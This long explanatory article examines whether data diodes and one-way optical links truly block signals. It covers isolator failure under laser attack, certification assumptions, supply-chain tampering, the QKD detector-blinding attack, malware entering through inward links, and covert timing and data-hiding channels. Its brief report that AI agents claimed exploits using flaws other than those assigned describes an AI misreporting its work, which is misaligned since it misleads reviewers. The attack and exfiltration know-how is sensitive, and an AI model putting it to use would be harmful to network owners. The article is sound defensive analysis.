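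Lasers can respond to far less light. Light injected backwards into a laser can make it emit brighter pulses. According to *Laser seeding attack in quantum key distribution* (2019), if an attacker injected 10 watts, more than 80 decibels of isolation would keep the pulses from one tested laser below twice their intended strength. Isolation of 80 decibels would reduce 10 watts to a tenth of a microwatt, which is still over a billion times more than the single-photon detector's flashes. Many laser packages contain a detector that monitors the output, so a hostile program with access to its readings might notice the brighter pulses.

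### What the laws of nature forbid

Physics supports the main argument for data diodes. Information needs a physical carrier, and a program can only operate the components it can reach. If no component on the receiving side can emit usable light towards the sending side, better software will not change that.

Physics does not support the stronger claim that the capacity of the blocked direction is exactly zero. Reciprocity means that a plain fibre carries light from either end, and any detector warmer than absolute zero emits some light into it. A hostile program could vary this light by making the receiving computer work hard, which would heat the detector. A rise of ten degrees would more than double the photons emitted into the fibre. Under the strict definition, a sending side equipped to count single photons could therefore learn something about the receiving side's behaviour.

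For ordinary equipment, the difference between zero and three photons a second has no practical effect. But it means the guarantee depends on how much light comes back, how much of that light the receiving side can vary, and what the sending side has to detect it with. An attacker who controls only software cannot install a better detector.

### What an optical isolator adds

An optical isolator lets light through in one direction and blocks most of it in the other. Light enters through a polariser, which passes only waves vibrating in one plane. A crystal in a magnet's field then turns that plane by 45 degrees, and a second polariser set at that angle lets the light out. The crystal turns returning light another 45 degrees the same way rather than undoing the first turn, so the light reaches the first polariser vibrating at a right angle to the plane that polariser passes and cannot get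 through. Designs that accept any polarisation use the same rotation with different optics.

Isolators let some backward light through. In *Protecting fiber-optic quantum key distribution sources against light-injection attacks* (2022), Ponosova, Ruzhitskaya and colleagues measured five ordinary commercial isolators of four models. The isolators weakened backward light by 37 to 62 decibels, so the weakest let through one part in 5,000 and the strongest one part in 1.6 million. Manufacturers had promised 28 to 55 decibels.

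That adds a lot of protection to a link where the backward light is already faint, but it helps less against an attacker with a powerful laser. To weaken one watt to 0.66 microwatts, an isolator must block about 62 decibels, and only the best of the five isolators did.

Strong light also weakens the isolator by heating its crystal. The hot crystal turns the light by a different angle, so some returning light gets past the polariser. Under a continuous laser of up to 6.7 watts, the five isolators lost between 15.2 and 34.5 decibels of isolation. The best one fell to 27.6 decibels at 3.4 watts, which would let about 6 milliwatts through. Forward light still passed with little extra loss, so an operator might notice nothing. Two isolators eventually burned out and then blocked light in both directions, which is a safe failure. Ponosova and colleagues therefore proposed adding a sacrificial isolator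 at the exposed end and leaving it out of the security calculation.

Ponosova, Zhluktova and colleagues later weakened isolators with less laser power. In *Pulsed laser attack at 1061 nm potentially compromises quantum key distribution* (2025), they used very short pulses at a wavelength for which the isolators were not designed. An average power of 17 milliwatts cut one isolator's protection by 19.5 decibels, from 65.4 to about 46, below the 55 its maker guaranteed. The protection recovered within a hundredth of a second after the laser stopped. They had only one sample left for this test and had already exposed it to stronger pulses, so the result needs repeating. Longer pulses averaging 1.16 watts permanently damaged both of the isolators they tried, leaving one with 33.7 decibels of protection.

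An attacker can also choose a wavelength at which the isolator works badly. *Preparing a commercial quantum key distribution system for certification against implementation loopholes* (2023) reports an isolator model that blocks only 11 decibels at 1,150 nanometres, so about 8% of the light gets through. An isolator is worth having as a second layer, but omitting the transmitter gives protection that doesn't depend on wavelength or temperature.

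### Three attackers

Suppose first that the attacker controls all the software on both hosts and nothing else. A diode with separate fibres, no return fibre, and a carrier source powered from the sending side will stop this attacker, however intelligent it is. Hostile programs can change what the sending side transmits, how hard the receiving computer works and whether the receiving computer's unused transmitter is on, but none of this puts a readable signal into the sending host. Stevens's build, Nilsen's build and the $70 build all stop this attacker. A link made from single-fibre transceivers does not, because it is an ordinary two-way connection under software control. A diode whose carrier source can be switched off from the receiving side also fails.

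An attacker who can also rewrite device firmware can swap the wire pairs on copper ports and turn indicator LEDs into receivers, and may be able to read a transceiver's internal measurements of light level. Nilsen's and Stevens's designs should still block a return signal, since firmware cannot add a missing fibre or make an ordinary photodetector emit enough light to be useful. The $70 build probably blocks one too, but its splitter leaves less margin because the sending converter has a working detector on the shared fibre. A one-way repeater like BAE Systems' stays one-way only if no reprogrammable component inside it can affect the direction. These conclusions rest mainly on calculation, since the experiments tested QKD parts and office LEDs, not firmware attacks on data diodes.

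Physics offers almost no protection once the attacker can touch the hardware at both ends. The attacker would restore an ordinary two-way link by peeling off the tape and connecting one fibre to the exposed transmitter and another to the sending converter's receive port. Replacing the detector with a component that can also transmit would be harder to see. Stevens therefore said that a diode usually needs physical protection against reconfiguration or bypass.

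In practice, the attacker may have physical access to only one end of the link, since the network on the far side of a diode is often the less trusted one. If the link carries data inward, outsiders may control the sending end. They could replace its transmitter with a powerful laser and a single-photon detector, then study the light that comes back from the protected side. One watt of light striking a bare fibre end would return about 35 milliwatts. A 46-decibel isolator would reduce that to 0.9 microwatts, which an ordinary receiver could still detect, but only the part that varies with the protected computer's activity would carry a secret.

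When a link only sends data out, outsiders may control the receiving end and can shine a laser back at the protected transmitter. To get a command through, they would also need hostile code on the protected side that could read the transmitter's response to the laser. Without such code, the laser might still damage the transmitter and cut off the outgoing data.

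## How anyone can know that an installed device is one-way

A sound design doesn't guarantee that data flows only one way if the installed device differs from it. An installer may connect a second fibre, a supplier may ship the wrong transceiver, or a spy may swap a part during delivery. The owner can inspect the device for such differences or rely on a laboratory that has examined another unit of the same product.

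### A diode that a losing candidate can check

Election officials need an outward link to publish results from a computer that no outsider should be able to reach. They also have to convince people who don't trust them that the link is one-way. In *Secure Data Export and Auditing using Data Diodes* (2006), Jones and Bowersox described a device designed to convince such people. Their slides on the project list losing candidates among the people who must be able to understand the design.

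Jones and Bowersox ruled out USB, FireWire and Ethernet because all three need some two-way exchange at a low level, even when the user's data goes only one way. They ruled out fibre because it is hard to tell which way a fibre device carries data without taking it apart. That left RS-232, the old serial port. Their diode sends data with a pair of red LEDs, has fewer than 20 components and no chips, and fits in a mint tin. An observer can lift out the circuit board, see all its copper traces on one side and compare them with documentation written for beginners. Jones and Bowersox also suggested splitting the circuit in two and mounting the halves on either side of the window that often separates the counting room from the observers.

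This simplicity makes the device slower. The prototype worked reliably at 9,600 bits a second under indoor lighting, which is about 100,000 times slower than the $70 gigabit build but plenty for vote totals.

Jones and Bowersox wanted to use cadmium sulphide photocells as the light detectors, since these look nothing like a light source, but the ones they tested could handle only a few bits a second. They settled for phototransistors, which come in the same packages as LEDs, and admitted that this made the device somewhat harder to audit. An observer can't tell by eye whether someone has fitted a different part. A plain LED can sense light, but probably too weakly to keep the link running. But a package containing both a phototransistor and a hidden LED would look right and work normally.

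Stevens trusted visual inspection more. He thought an owner should easily be able to verify that nobody has replaced the detector, but he did not explain how. The disagreement arises partly because the devices differ. In his build the missing return cable is in plain view, but a sealed fibre product reveals nothing from outside. Opening it helps, since Gleeson and Donovan could tell a transceiver's transmitting and receiving circuits apart, but a light detector is a speck of semiconductor inside a small can, and few owners could tell what else the can contains.

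An owner can also connect an optical power meter to the receiving device's input. The meter should read almost nothing, whereas an ordinary transmitter like the Allied Telesis one would send up to 40 microwatts into it. This test would expose a wrong part or a crude swap, but it would miss an emitter that stays dark until a particular sequence of data arrives, and nobody can try every sequence.

A design that is easy to check is often easy to change. Menoher (2013), in *All Data Diodes Are Not Equal*, points out that when security depends on how the cables are arranged, rearranging them removes that security, whether by accident or on purpose. He preferred special one-way circuits at both ends of the link, inside a case that the owner can lock. Menoher was writing for Owl Computing Technologies, which sells such circuits, but his point about accidents is fair. However, a sealed case also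 hides the circuits from the owner, who then has to trust somebody who has looked inside.

### What a certificate covers

Common Criteria is an international standard for independent evaluation of security products. The maker first writes a document called a security target, which defines the part of the product to be evaluated, the threats it should counter and what it must do. A laboratory checks the product against that document, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

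The assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, measures how thoroughly a product was evaluated. The Hague Security Delta's *Understanding the Strategic and Technical Significance of Technology for Security* notes that the levels differ in the amount of testing and design analysis. At EAL7, the maker must describe and verify the design mathematically. The level does not measure how much the product protects, so a device with one narrow function can earn EAL7 while a product that does far more earns EAL2.

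Every security target also contains environmental assumptions, which are conditions the evaluators take as given, such as the device being kept in a locked room. If one of these conditions is false in the buyer's building, the certificate's conclusions don't apply there.

The National Information Assurance Partnership, the American certification scheme, certified the Tenix diode and described its evaluation in *Validation Report Tenix Interactive Link Data Diode Device* (2005). Italy's national cybersecurity agency, the Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale, certified a newer product in *OPSWAT NetWall Optical Diode OD-101 v1.0.1* (2024). The Italian certificate runs until August 2029, according to the entry *OPSWAT NetWall Optical Diode OD-101 v1.0.1* in sec-certs, a database of certificates.

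| | Tenix data diode | OPSWAT NetWall OD-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance level | EAL7, with extra analysis of covert channels | EAL4, with a tougher vulnerability analysis and two other additions |
| Evaluated part | Hardware only | Two software packages, described together with modified transceivers |
| Property claimed | Information on the receiving side stays confidential from the sending side | The receiving module cannot transmit to the sending module, which cannot receive from it |
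| Assumed physical protection | Storage and operation to the receiving network's security standard, and no eavesdropping on stray electromagnetic signals | Access-controlled rooms for the appliances, the fibre and the configuration console |
| Assumed about staff | Authorised, trained and not hostile | Nobody with authorised physical access acts maliciously or tries to get around the security |
| Assumed about other connections | Diodes of this type are the only link between the networks | The product is the only link between the networks |

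The Tenix evaluation comes close to what the diode's advocates promise. The device needs no configuration beyond plugging in the cables, and mistakes in the surrounding software cannot expose the receiving side's secrets. COACT, a commercial laboratory, reran all the maker's tests and added no functional tests of its own because the device was so simple. Its penetration testers concentrated on the tamper-resistant seals. A team from the US National Security Agency (NSA) did most of the work that only EAL7 requires and tested the device with access to its schematics.

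The evaluators examined only confidentiality, not whether the sending side could corrupt the receiving side's data or disable its computers. Their conclusions also apply only to the exact version they examined. A later *Validation Report Tenix Interactive Link Data Diode Device* records that when Tenix modified the device, the NSA had to evaluate it again, even though the changes affected only the most detailed design documents.

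The OPSWAT documents are harder to interpret. The Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale defines the evaluated part as two software packages and "not a hardware specification". But elsewhere it puts the modified transceivers inside the evaluated boundary, as does the maker's own *Security Target OPSWAT NetWall Optical Diode* (Fernández Otero, 2024). The sending transceivers lack the optics and circuitry to receive, and the receiving ones lack those needed to send.

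This is more than a drafting problem, because the missing optics make the link one-way, and the customer's best check covers only the software. A customer can check the software precisely by computing its hash (a digest of the file) and comparing it with the published value. For the hardware, the customer compares the serial numbers on the labels with those on the invoice, which proves little about the components behind the labels.

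Fernández Otero also claims more than Tenix did. The sending module strips out network addresses so that the receiving side cannot map the sending network. This function depends on software, so a bad update could disable it, but no update could add a missing light source.

The assurance each certificate gives depends on the attacker's intelligence. The OPSWAT product's added vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.5, tests resistance to attackers with "high" attack potential. Common Criteria scores that potential by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs. The scale continues to "beyond high", and a product can pass with weaknesses that only an attacker at that level could exploit. The Italian agency adds that a certificate does not guarantee that a product has no vulnerabilities, and that someone may find one later.

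The buyer has to make sure that the evaluations' assumptions hold. One assumption in both evaluations was that no other connection joins the two networks, which is also the fourth premise of the argument for the diode. OPSWAT's own test rig included a third network with access to both sides, for configuration and testing. That is harmless in a laboratory, but a customer who kept such a network running would violate the assumption.

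Some users also have to consider who evaluated the device. The NSA's approval would reassure an American defence contractor but might make a foreign government suspicious. In their slides, Jones and Bowersox called EAL7 insufficient if people don't trust the certifying agency, and asked what would happen if the maker cheated after certification. They wanted open documentation, and they wanted observers to have the right to inspect the whole mechanism.

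### "Diode" and "gateway"

Makers disagree about what to call these products. In a 2020 sales document, *Data Diodes and "Unidirectional Gateways"*, Owl Cyber Defense claims that the term "unidirectional gateway" was invented for products that do not meet the certification standards for true data diodes. Owl adds that such products start from two-way technology, while diodes are one-way from the outset and "cannot be compromised".

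The certificates do not support this division. OCSI's *OPSWAT NetWall Unidirectional Security Gateway USG-100 v1.0.0* (2025) gives a product with "gateway" in its name the same EAL4 level, with the same additions, as OPSWAT's "Optical Diode". OCSI, the Italian agency, also describes the Optical Diode as "unidirectional security gateway software". The Hague Security Delta, a Dutch security network, treats the two terms as synonyms.

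Owl has a point about two-way technology, but a device's name doesn't show whether it uses that technology. Stevens built a diode from two-way transceivers, and so did Story and den Besten. It is more useful to ask what someone would have to change to make the link carry data backwards, and who is able to change it.

If the receiving end has no light source, an attacker has to install one by hand to send data back. If a programmable chip decides which way data flows, the owner must also trust the chip's firmware, everyone who can update it and the tools that produced it. Checking the chip once is not enough, because the next update may change which way data flows.

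Some products can reverse direction on purpose, for example to send out readings most of the time and occasionally let in an update. Such a link is two-way over its whole life, so it is not perfectly one-way. A hostile program can store a stolen key and wait for the next reversal. Between reversals, the guarantee also depends on who can operate the switch. If only a person standing at the device can operate it, the owner must trust the people with access to the room. If a networked computer can operate it, an attacker who takes over that computer controls the direction of the link.

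### Parts swapped before delivery

The National Information Assurance Partnership listed tampering during delivery among the threats that the Tenix diode had to counter, and governments do tamper with equipment in transit. In 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA document from 2010 that describes staff intercepting shipments of servers and routers, installing surveillance implants and sending the packages on.

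Reversing a well-designed diode requires both a hidden light source in the receiving device and something on the sending side to detect the light. With the OPSWAT design, an attacker would have to alter the transceivers at both ends, because the genuine sending transceiver has no receiver. The transceivers are plug-in modules, and the two ends share a single fibre. Someone who replaced both modules with ordinary two-way modules for single fibres, and who controlled the software on both appliances, would have a normal two-way connection without adding a cable. The $70 build may be more exposed because its splitter already directs a little returning light to a working detector, so altering one part might be enough to reverse it.

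Seals and serial numbers deter casual tampering, but an intelligence agency can probably copy both. A buyer can make tampering harder by getting the two ends of the link from unrelated suppliers, so that an attacker has to compromise both.

Ordinary shop parts are also harder for an attacker to target than specialist appliances. An attacker can easily pick out a box marked "data diode" and addressed to a defence ministry, but a media converter from a retailer's shelf could be going anywhere. Shop parts are also cheap enough to destroy for inspection. Suppose a buyer orders ten converters, installs one at random and takes the other nine apart. If an attacker has altered one of the ten, there is a 90% chance that it is among those inspected. If the attacker has altered all ten, the buyer has nine chances to notice. Few buyers would do the same with an $80,000 appliance. The method only works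 if the inspector can see the alteration, and a more capable attacker will hide it better.

### Quantum key distribution as a precedent

Quantum key distribution (QKD) shows that a guarantee from physics can also depend on the equipment that implements it. In the standard scheme, the sender encodes each bit in a very faint pulse of light, ideally a single photon, using one of two settings chosen at random. The receiver measures each photon with a randomly chosen setting, and the two parties later discard every bit for which their settings differed. An eavesdropper who measures every photon and sends on a replacement has to guess the settings. Her wrong guesses put errors into about a quarter of the remaining bits, and the two parties notice. Physicists have proved the scheme secure under certain assumptions about the equipment, and sellers have advertised it as security guaranteed by the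 laws of physics.

In 2010, Lars Lydersen, Vadim Makarov and colleagues described an attack on the detectors in *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination*. They tested commercial systems from ID Quantique and MagiQ Technologies. The attack works as follows:

1. The eavesdropper cuts into the fibre and measures each photon with a random setting, just as the receiver would.
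2. She shines a steady bright light at the receiver's detectors. The current it produces pulls down their voltage, so they stop responding to single photons and react only to pulses above a certain brightness.
3. After each measurement, she sends the receiver a bright pulse that carries her result and her setting.
4. If the receiver has chosen the same setting, all the light reaches one detector, which clicks and records her bit. If not, the light divides between two detectors and is too weak to trigger either.

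The receiver therefore records only bits that the eavesdropper already has, without the errors that should reveal her. Lydersen and colleagues showed that they could control the detectors of both systems this way. In 2011, Ilja Gerhardt and colleagues built the complete eavesdropper, attached it to a working 290-metre link in Singapore and obtained the entire key unnoticed. Neither attack contradicted quantum mechanics, because the proofs applied to detectors that respond to single photons and the bright light had stopped the real ones from doing so.

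Zhiliang Yuan and colleagues at Toshiba replied in 2010 that properly set up detectors resist blinding and that monitoring their current would reveal the bright light. ID Quantique tried varying the detectors' sensitivity at random, but Anqi Huang, Makarov and colleagues reported in 2016 that a modified attack defeated this. Hoi-Kwong Lo, Marcos Curty and Bing Qi proposed a more thorough solution in 2012. Both users send light to a station between them that may belong to the eavesdropper, and controlling its detectors gains her nothing. Device-independent QKD, which experimenters first demonstrated in 2022, also lets users test the quantum behaviour of equipment whose inner workings they don't trust. Users must still assume that the equipment has no hidden way to send the key out of the building, and a diode is meant to provide that kind of assurance.

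Government agencies have been unconvinced by quantum key distribution (QKD). In 2020, Britain's NCSC declined to endorse it for government or military use. The NSA also advises against it for national security systems, arguing that its actual security comes from hardware and engineering rather than from physics. In 2024, the French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies concluded that QKD suits only niche uses for now, and gave priority to new ciphers that run on ordinary computers and should resist quantum computers. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein had made a stronger objection in 2018, arguing that the laws of physics cause information about a device's secrets to leave the room, and that the security proofs do not account for this.

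In 2023, Renato Renner and Ramona Wolf responded that they considered some of the NSA's objections unjustified and expected engineers to solve the rest in the foreseeable future. Certification is one way to address those remaining problems, and ETSI, a European standards body, published a Common Criteria template for QKD equipment that year. Researchers were still finding gaps in 2025, when Ponosova, Zhluktova and colleagues weakened protective isolators with short laser pulses. Most of the dispute is now about how soon, and at what cost, the equipment can meet the assumptions in the security proofs.

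Data diodes can also differ from their models, but a QKD receiver's task is much harder. It must accept light from a fibre that the enemy may control, respond correctly to single photons and keep its settings secret. The blinding attack forced an existing part of the receiver into a different mode. A diode without a return transmitter has no comparable part, and shining a bright light at an ordinary photodetector does not turn it into a usable transmitter. The attack is a more worrying precedent for diodes that contain splitters, isolators or programmable repeaters, because their security depends on how working parts behave under conditions that the designer may not have tested.

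Specialists have been attacking quantum key distribution equipment and publishing the results for well over a decade. Data diodes have had far less public scrutiny of this kind, so the shortage of published attacks on them is only weak evidence that installed devices match their designs.

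## What hostile data can do in the permitted direction

Even a perfect diode delivers whatever the sending side puts into it. The argument's third premise, that the feared harm needs a signal in the blocked direction, therefore holds for only some attacks. The table shows what an attacker can do through the link alone.

| | Secrets | Data and machines |
|---|---|---|
| Sending side | Can leave through the link | Out of the attacker's reach |
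| Receiving side | Cannot leave through the link | Exposed to whatever arrives |

An inward link puts the protected network on the receiving side, so its secrets are safe but its machines are exposed. An outward link puts it on the sending side, where the reverse is true. This is a practical case of the conflict between the Bell-LaPadula and Biba rules, and some vendors acknowledge it. Nexor's *Protecting Confidential information Using Data Diodes* calls the diode the best possible technology for confidentiality, but says that the technology around it, such as content checking, affects integrity and availability (whether a system works when people need it).

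### Malware through an inward link

Suppose an attacker controls a computer on the sending side and sends a document to someone in a classified network. The receiving host's network card and operating system handle the packets first. Then the receiving program reassembles the file, a virus checker may scan it, and a word processor opens it. All of these process bytes the attacker chose. If one mishandles unusual input, a malformed file can make it run the attacker's instructions.

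Stevens discussed this threat in 1999. An attacker could import a program and find a way to run it, or send a Word document containing a hostile macro, a small program that runs inside the document. Once running, the code could destroy or manipulate data, or overload the system until it stopped working. He pointed out that every method of importing data carries these risks, so replacing the diode with hand-carried disks would not remove them.

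The secrets still cannot leave through the link, even if malicious software is running on both networks.

An attacker can commit sabotage or extortion without a return path. Ransomware can carry a public key, which locks files but cannot unlock them, and display a demand on the victim's screen. If the victim pays, the attacker can send the matching private key in through the diode. The attacker can also send the malware new instructions through it.

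OPSWAT's point about missing feedback holds for an operator outside an inward link, who cannot see what the malware has done. But the malware can observe the network it has entered, so if one method of spreading fails, it can detect the failure and try another. Stuxnet could already act without instructions from outside, and a more capable program would depend even less on its operator.

The malware usually spreads next from the receiving host to other machines, which security specialists call lateral movement. NCSC recommends limiting this by dividing a network into small segments. For example, a sensor might be allowed to communicate only with its own controller. This segmentation is only as secure as the equipment that separates the segments.

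Incoming data can also stop a receiver without taking it over. On Linux, the receiving programs that Story and den Besten tested had a 213-kilobyte buffer for unread packets. At a gigabit per second, that buffer fills in less than two milliseconds, after which new packets are lost. An attacker who floods the link can therefore crowd out legitimate data. Story and den Besten also accidentally crashed several Mac minis, both senders and receivers. In three long tests with repeated one-terabit streams, the operating system failed after 35, 48 and 71 hours, apparently because of a bug in Apple's software.

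More simply, an attacker who controls the sending host can stop sending data or send false information, and the diode cannot prevent either.

For some networks, exposure to hostile data is an acceptable risk. NCSC suggests diodes for bringing logs and recorded network traffic into an isolated monitoring network. This data is hard to inspect, and malware in a log entry might take over the monitoring computers, but it could not use the link to get back into the network they monitor.

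### Attacking without a reply

The missing reply does make an inward attack harder. On an ordinary network, an attacker can often query a machine to learn what software it runs, send an attack built for that version and see whether it worked. A diode blocks the replies that would reveal the version and the result.

A hypothetical example illustrates how much that matters. An attacker has N payloads, each built for a different version and configuration of the receiving software. Exactly one fits the target, but the attacker does not know which, so they try them in random order. A wrong payload usually has no effect, but with probability q it disables the receiver and ends the attack.

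The right payload is equally likely to be in any position in the sequence. If it is in position k, the receiver must first survive k − 1 wrong payloads, which has probability (1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹. The attacker's overall chance is the average over all N positions:

P(success) = [1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … + (1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹] / N = (1 − (1 − q)ᴺ) / (Nq)

| Number of possible payloads, N | Success if q = 1% | Success if q = 10% |
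|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 96% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% |

With q at 1%, an attacker who has to try 1,000 possibilities succeeds about 10% of the time, while one who can narrow them to ten succeeds about 96% of the time without receiving any reply.

Information that narrows the list can come from outside the link. An attacker might buy the same product, read open-source code, study procurement notices or question a former employee. If the attacker is 90% sure that a particular one of the 1,000 payloads is right, trying it first raises the chance of success from 10% to about 91%. A more capable attacker will make better guesses, and may also be able to build one payload that works on many versions.

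Defenders can influence q. A receiver that shuts down for good at the first malformed packet raises q to 100% and lowers the attacker's chance of success to 1/N, or 10% for ten payloads. But then anyone on the sending side can cut off the data with one bad packet. Restarting the receiver automatically after each crash keeps data flowing but lets the attacker try every payload on the list.

The example assumes that one payload works. No payload would work against a receiver with no exploitable flaw, so security depends heavily on the code that processes incoming data.

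### How much code the data reaches

Story and den Besten counted the lines of code in three open-source programs for one-way transfers:

| Program | Language | Lines in the program | Lines in separate dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| pydiode | Python | 1,887 | None beyond Python's standard library |
| UDPcast | C | 7,709 | None |
| lidi | Rust | 3,592 | 887,355 |

One person could read all of pydiode in a few days. The dependencies of lidi, a program from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, are almost 250 times longer than lidi itself, so nobody is likely to read all of the code.

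These totals are only a rough guide to the risk. Much of the code in a dependency may never touch incoming data. Python and Rust also prevent most of the memory errors that attackers exploit in C programs. The total for pydiode leaves out the Python interpreter and its standard library, which are far larger than pydiode itself. The operating system also handles the packets before any of the three programs do, and its core, the Linux kernel, has more than 40 million lines.

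AI systems are now finding flaws in code of that size. In August 2025, the finalists in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software, according to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026). Fourteen months later, OpenAI ran a new model on the Linux kernel. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports OpenAI's own results. AI agents selected about 7% of the kernel and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents reproduced about three quarters of them and built working attacks on 948. The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,279 for each flaw with a working attack.

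In an early run, the agents reported 200 successful attacks, but human reviewers found that 20 had used a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI then added an independent check.

These 948 flaws allow someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine to take full control of it, so they would not let anyone in through a diode. But they weaken the common precaution of running the receiving program under an account with few privileges, because an attacker who took over that program could then use a kernel flaw to take over the whole host.

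Web browsers are a closer comparison because they also have to process data chosen by strangers. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that the same model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox, which Mozilla has since fixed. None of these tests involved a diode's receiving software, so they do not show how many flaws it contains.

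Finding flaws also takes less skill than it did. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 websites use. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed across all software in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Some of that rise may reflect more thorough reporting, but ITPro cites Google figures that show similar growth in the number of vulnerabilities attackers exploit.

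Defenders can use the same tools, and searching a short program thoroughly takes little effort. OpenAI's model also wrote a patch for each Linux flaw. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true".

Networks behind diodes are often slow to install security fixes. NCSC notes that industrial networks frequently contain products that no longer receive security updates, and that some operators choose not to update for operational reasons. They have some reason to be cautious, since Hendrix and Faler report a week of outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations that may have come from hurried patching. But every published patch gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs, so an attacker may not need to discover a new flaw to attack a network that is a year behind on updates.

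### Making incoming data safe

Stevens proposed adding a packet filter and a virus checker to an inward link. The filter would block everything except traffic addressed to the diode's own software, and the virus checker would examine the contents. Where the threat justified it, an organisation could also forbid anyone to run imported code. Stevens did not claim that these measures were as trustworthy as the diode. He thought that configuring them was not especially critical to security and could depend on the resources available.

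Official advice has become much stricter. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) is written for organisations that expect attackers to exploit unknown vulnerabilities and to combine several in one attack. It says no single appliance between two networks can eliminate the risk. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* lists AI-enabled discovery of weaknesses among the reasons for the guidance. It also says the guidance treats data import as a series of steps that gradually build confidence in the data.

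In the *Secure Connectivity Principles*, NCSC and its partner agencies say that a diode "solely ensures data directionality". They consider it inadequate to pass untrusted content through a diode and rely on software on the trusted side to make it safe, because that software may have flaws. At a minimum, they expect hardware to check the content's structure first.

#### Simple formats

The check is easiest when the format is simple. Suppose every message is exactly eight bytes long and contains a sensor number, a time and a temperature. A small circuit can confirm that the sensor exists, that the time is later than the previous one and that the temperature is between −50 and 400 degrees, and discard any message that fails. NCSC calls this a "known good" model, because it admits only data that matches a description of legitimate data and does not try to recognise attacks.

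Simple checks on incoming data can make security less dependent on the attacker's intelligence. No general method can decide whether any given program is harmful, but checking whether three numbers are within range is easy. Engineers can prove that a checker this simple handles every possible message correctly. That proof holds however intelligent the attacker is, provided that the circuit matches the design.

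Similar proofs exist for larger programs. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, behaves as its specification requires. A receiving program the size of pydiode is small enough to verify this way. But the proof would also have to cover the software it runs on, which is one reason to put the check in hardware.

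#### Rebuilding complex files

Most offices also need to import documents, pictures and spreadsheets, and for these a full description of legitimate data is much longer. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) explains one answer, content disarm and reconstruction. Software takes a file apart, discards anything that does not conform to the file type's specification and builds a new file from the rest. It does the same to any embedded files. Converting a file to another format and losing some detail can also help, because an attack often depends on the exact bytes of the original. For example, converting a page to a picture keeps the words but removes the macros.

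Attackers can target the software that does this work. Everfox, which sells a product of this kind, warns that a complex file checker may mishandle an invalid PDF and let an attacker take control of it. Doing the complex work before the diode therefore makes sense, because a takeover there does less harm. Glasswall, another vendor, describes a design in which software transforms the file and a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with configurable circuits, verifies the result before transfer.

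If the FPGA accepts only a simple structure, an attacker who takes over the first stage can send only files with that structure, unless the attacker can also reconfigure the chip. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that as data gets more complex, confidence in the checks falls and the risk of importing malware rises.

Encoded data is also harder to check. NCSC gives the example of a field containing base64, which represents arbitrary data as ordinary letters and digits. A checker can confirm that the letters and digits are valid without checking what they encode, so it should also decode the field and check the contents.

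No format check can verify that a message is true. A reading of 80 degrees passes the eight-byte check even if the real temperature is 300. An attacker can also send a correctly formatted email asking an employee to delete a backup, which works if the employee complies.

### Secrets through an outward link

A diode that sends data out of the protected network reverses the exposure, because malware inside can use the diode to send out stolen data and report back. OPSWAT describes such a link in its article on AI malware, with light passing from a high-security source inside to a lower-security destination outside. Yet it says that attempts to steal data "hit a physical dead end" and that malware in the plant has no outbound route for reporting back.

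OPSWAT is right that nobody can send commands to the malware through an outward link, but its statement about theft would be right only for an inward link.

A one-way gateway that sends data out can make theft harder. It usually forwards only selected data, such as readings and logs, so malware may not be able to send arbitrary files. However, software on the sending side selects the data, and malware that controls this software can change the selection. A thief outside also cannot ask for a particular document or request a missing piece again, but malware can send everything twice in case pieces are lost, as legitimate programs do.

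Stevens warned that secrets might leave through an outward link by accident or because hostile code sent them.

In return, the link strongly protects the integrity of the sending network. Even system administrators on the receiving side cannot use the link to break into the sending side, and altering their copy of a database does not affect the original. NCSC recommends a similar arrangement for plant data. The operator copies the plant's record of readings one way to an intermediate network, and office staff query the copy.

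In an election, the missing inward path also keeps malware in the counting system from receiving a signal to cheat. Jones and Bowersox refused to allow even one bit back into that system, because the bit could mean "nobody is watching so it is safe to cheat now". They also considered malware that needs no such signal and is triggered by the voting machine's clock instead. To prevent this, they proposed a second diode inside the machine, with the clock on its far side. The vote-collecting part could send events to be logged with the time, but could not read the clock.

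### Hiding data in permitted traffic

Malware can hide stolen data in legitimate traffic. Suppose a plant sends out 100 temperature readings a second, accurate to a tenth of a degree. The last digit fluctuates anyway, so a hostile program could make it even to send a 0 and odd to send a 1, and the readings would remain plausible. This would send a 256-bit key in under three seconds, or about a megabyte in a day.

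Jones and Bowersox worried in particular that a secret key could leak. Their election computer adds a code to its results so that the public can detect forgeries, and only someone who holds the key can produce that code. If a corrupt program smuggled out the key, an attacker could publish false results with valid codes. They identified two places where the program could hide the key.

#### Timing

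A serial link sends characters one at a time, and a program can slightly lengthen or shorten the pauses between characters. If each pause encodes one bit, about five lines of election results could carry a 256-bit key. Jones and Bowersox considered this a mild threat, because most operating systems make such short delays hard to control and to measure. They recommended that anyone auditing the source code look for delays that vary.

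A more reliable remedy is to send data at a constant rate. Story and den Besten also recommend this, though their reason is that filling the gaps with repeats and padding makes transfers more predictable. But a compromised sending host could still vary the timing, so separate hardware would have to collect the data and release it on a fixed schedule.

#### Formatting

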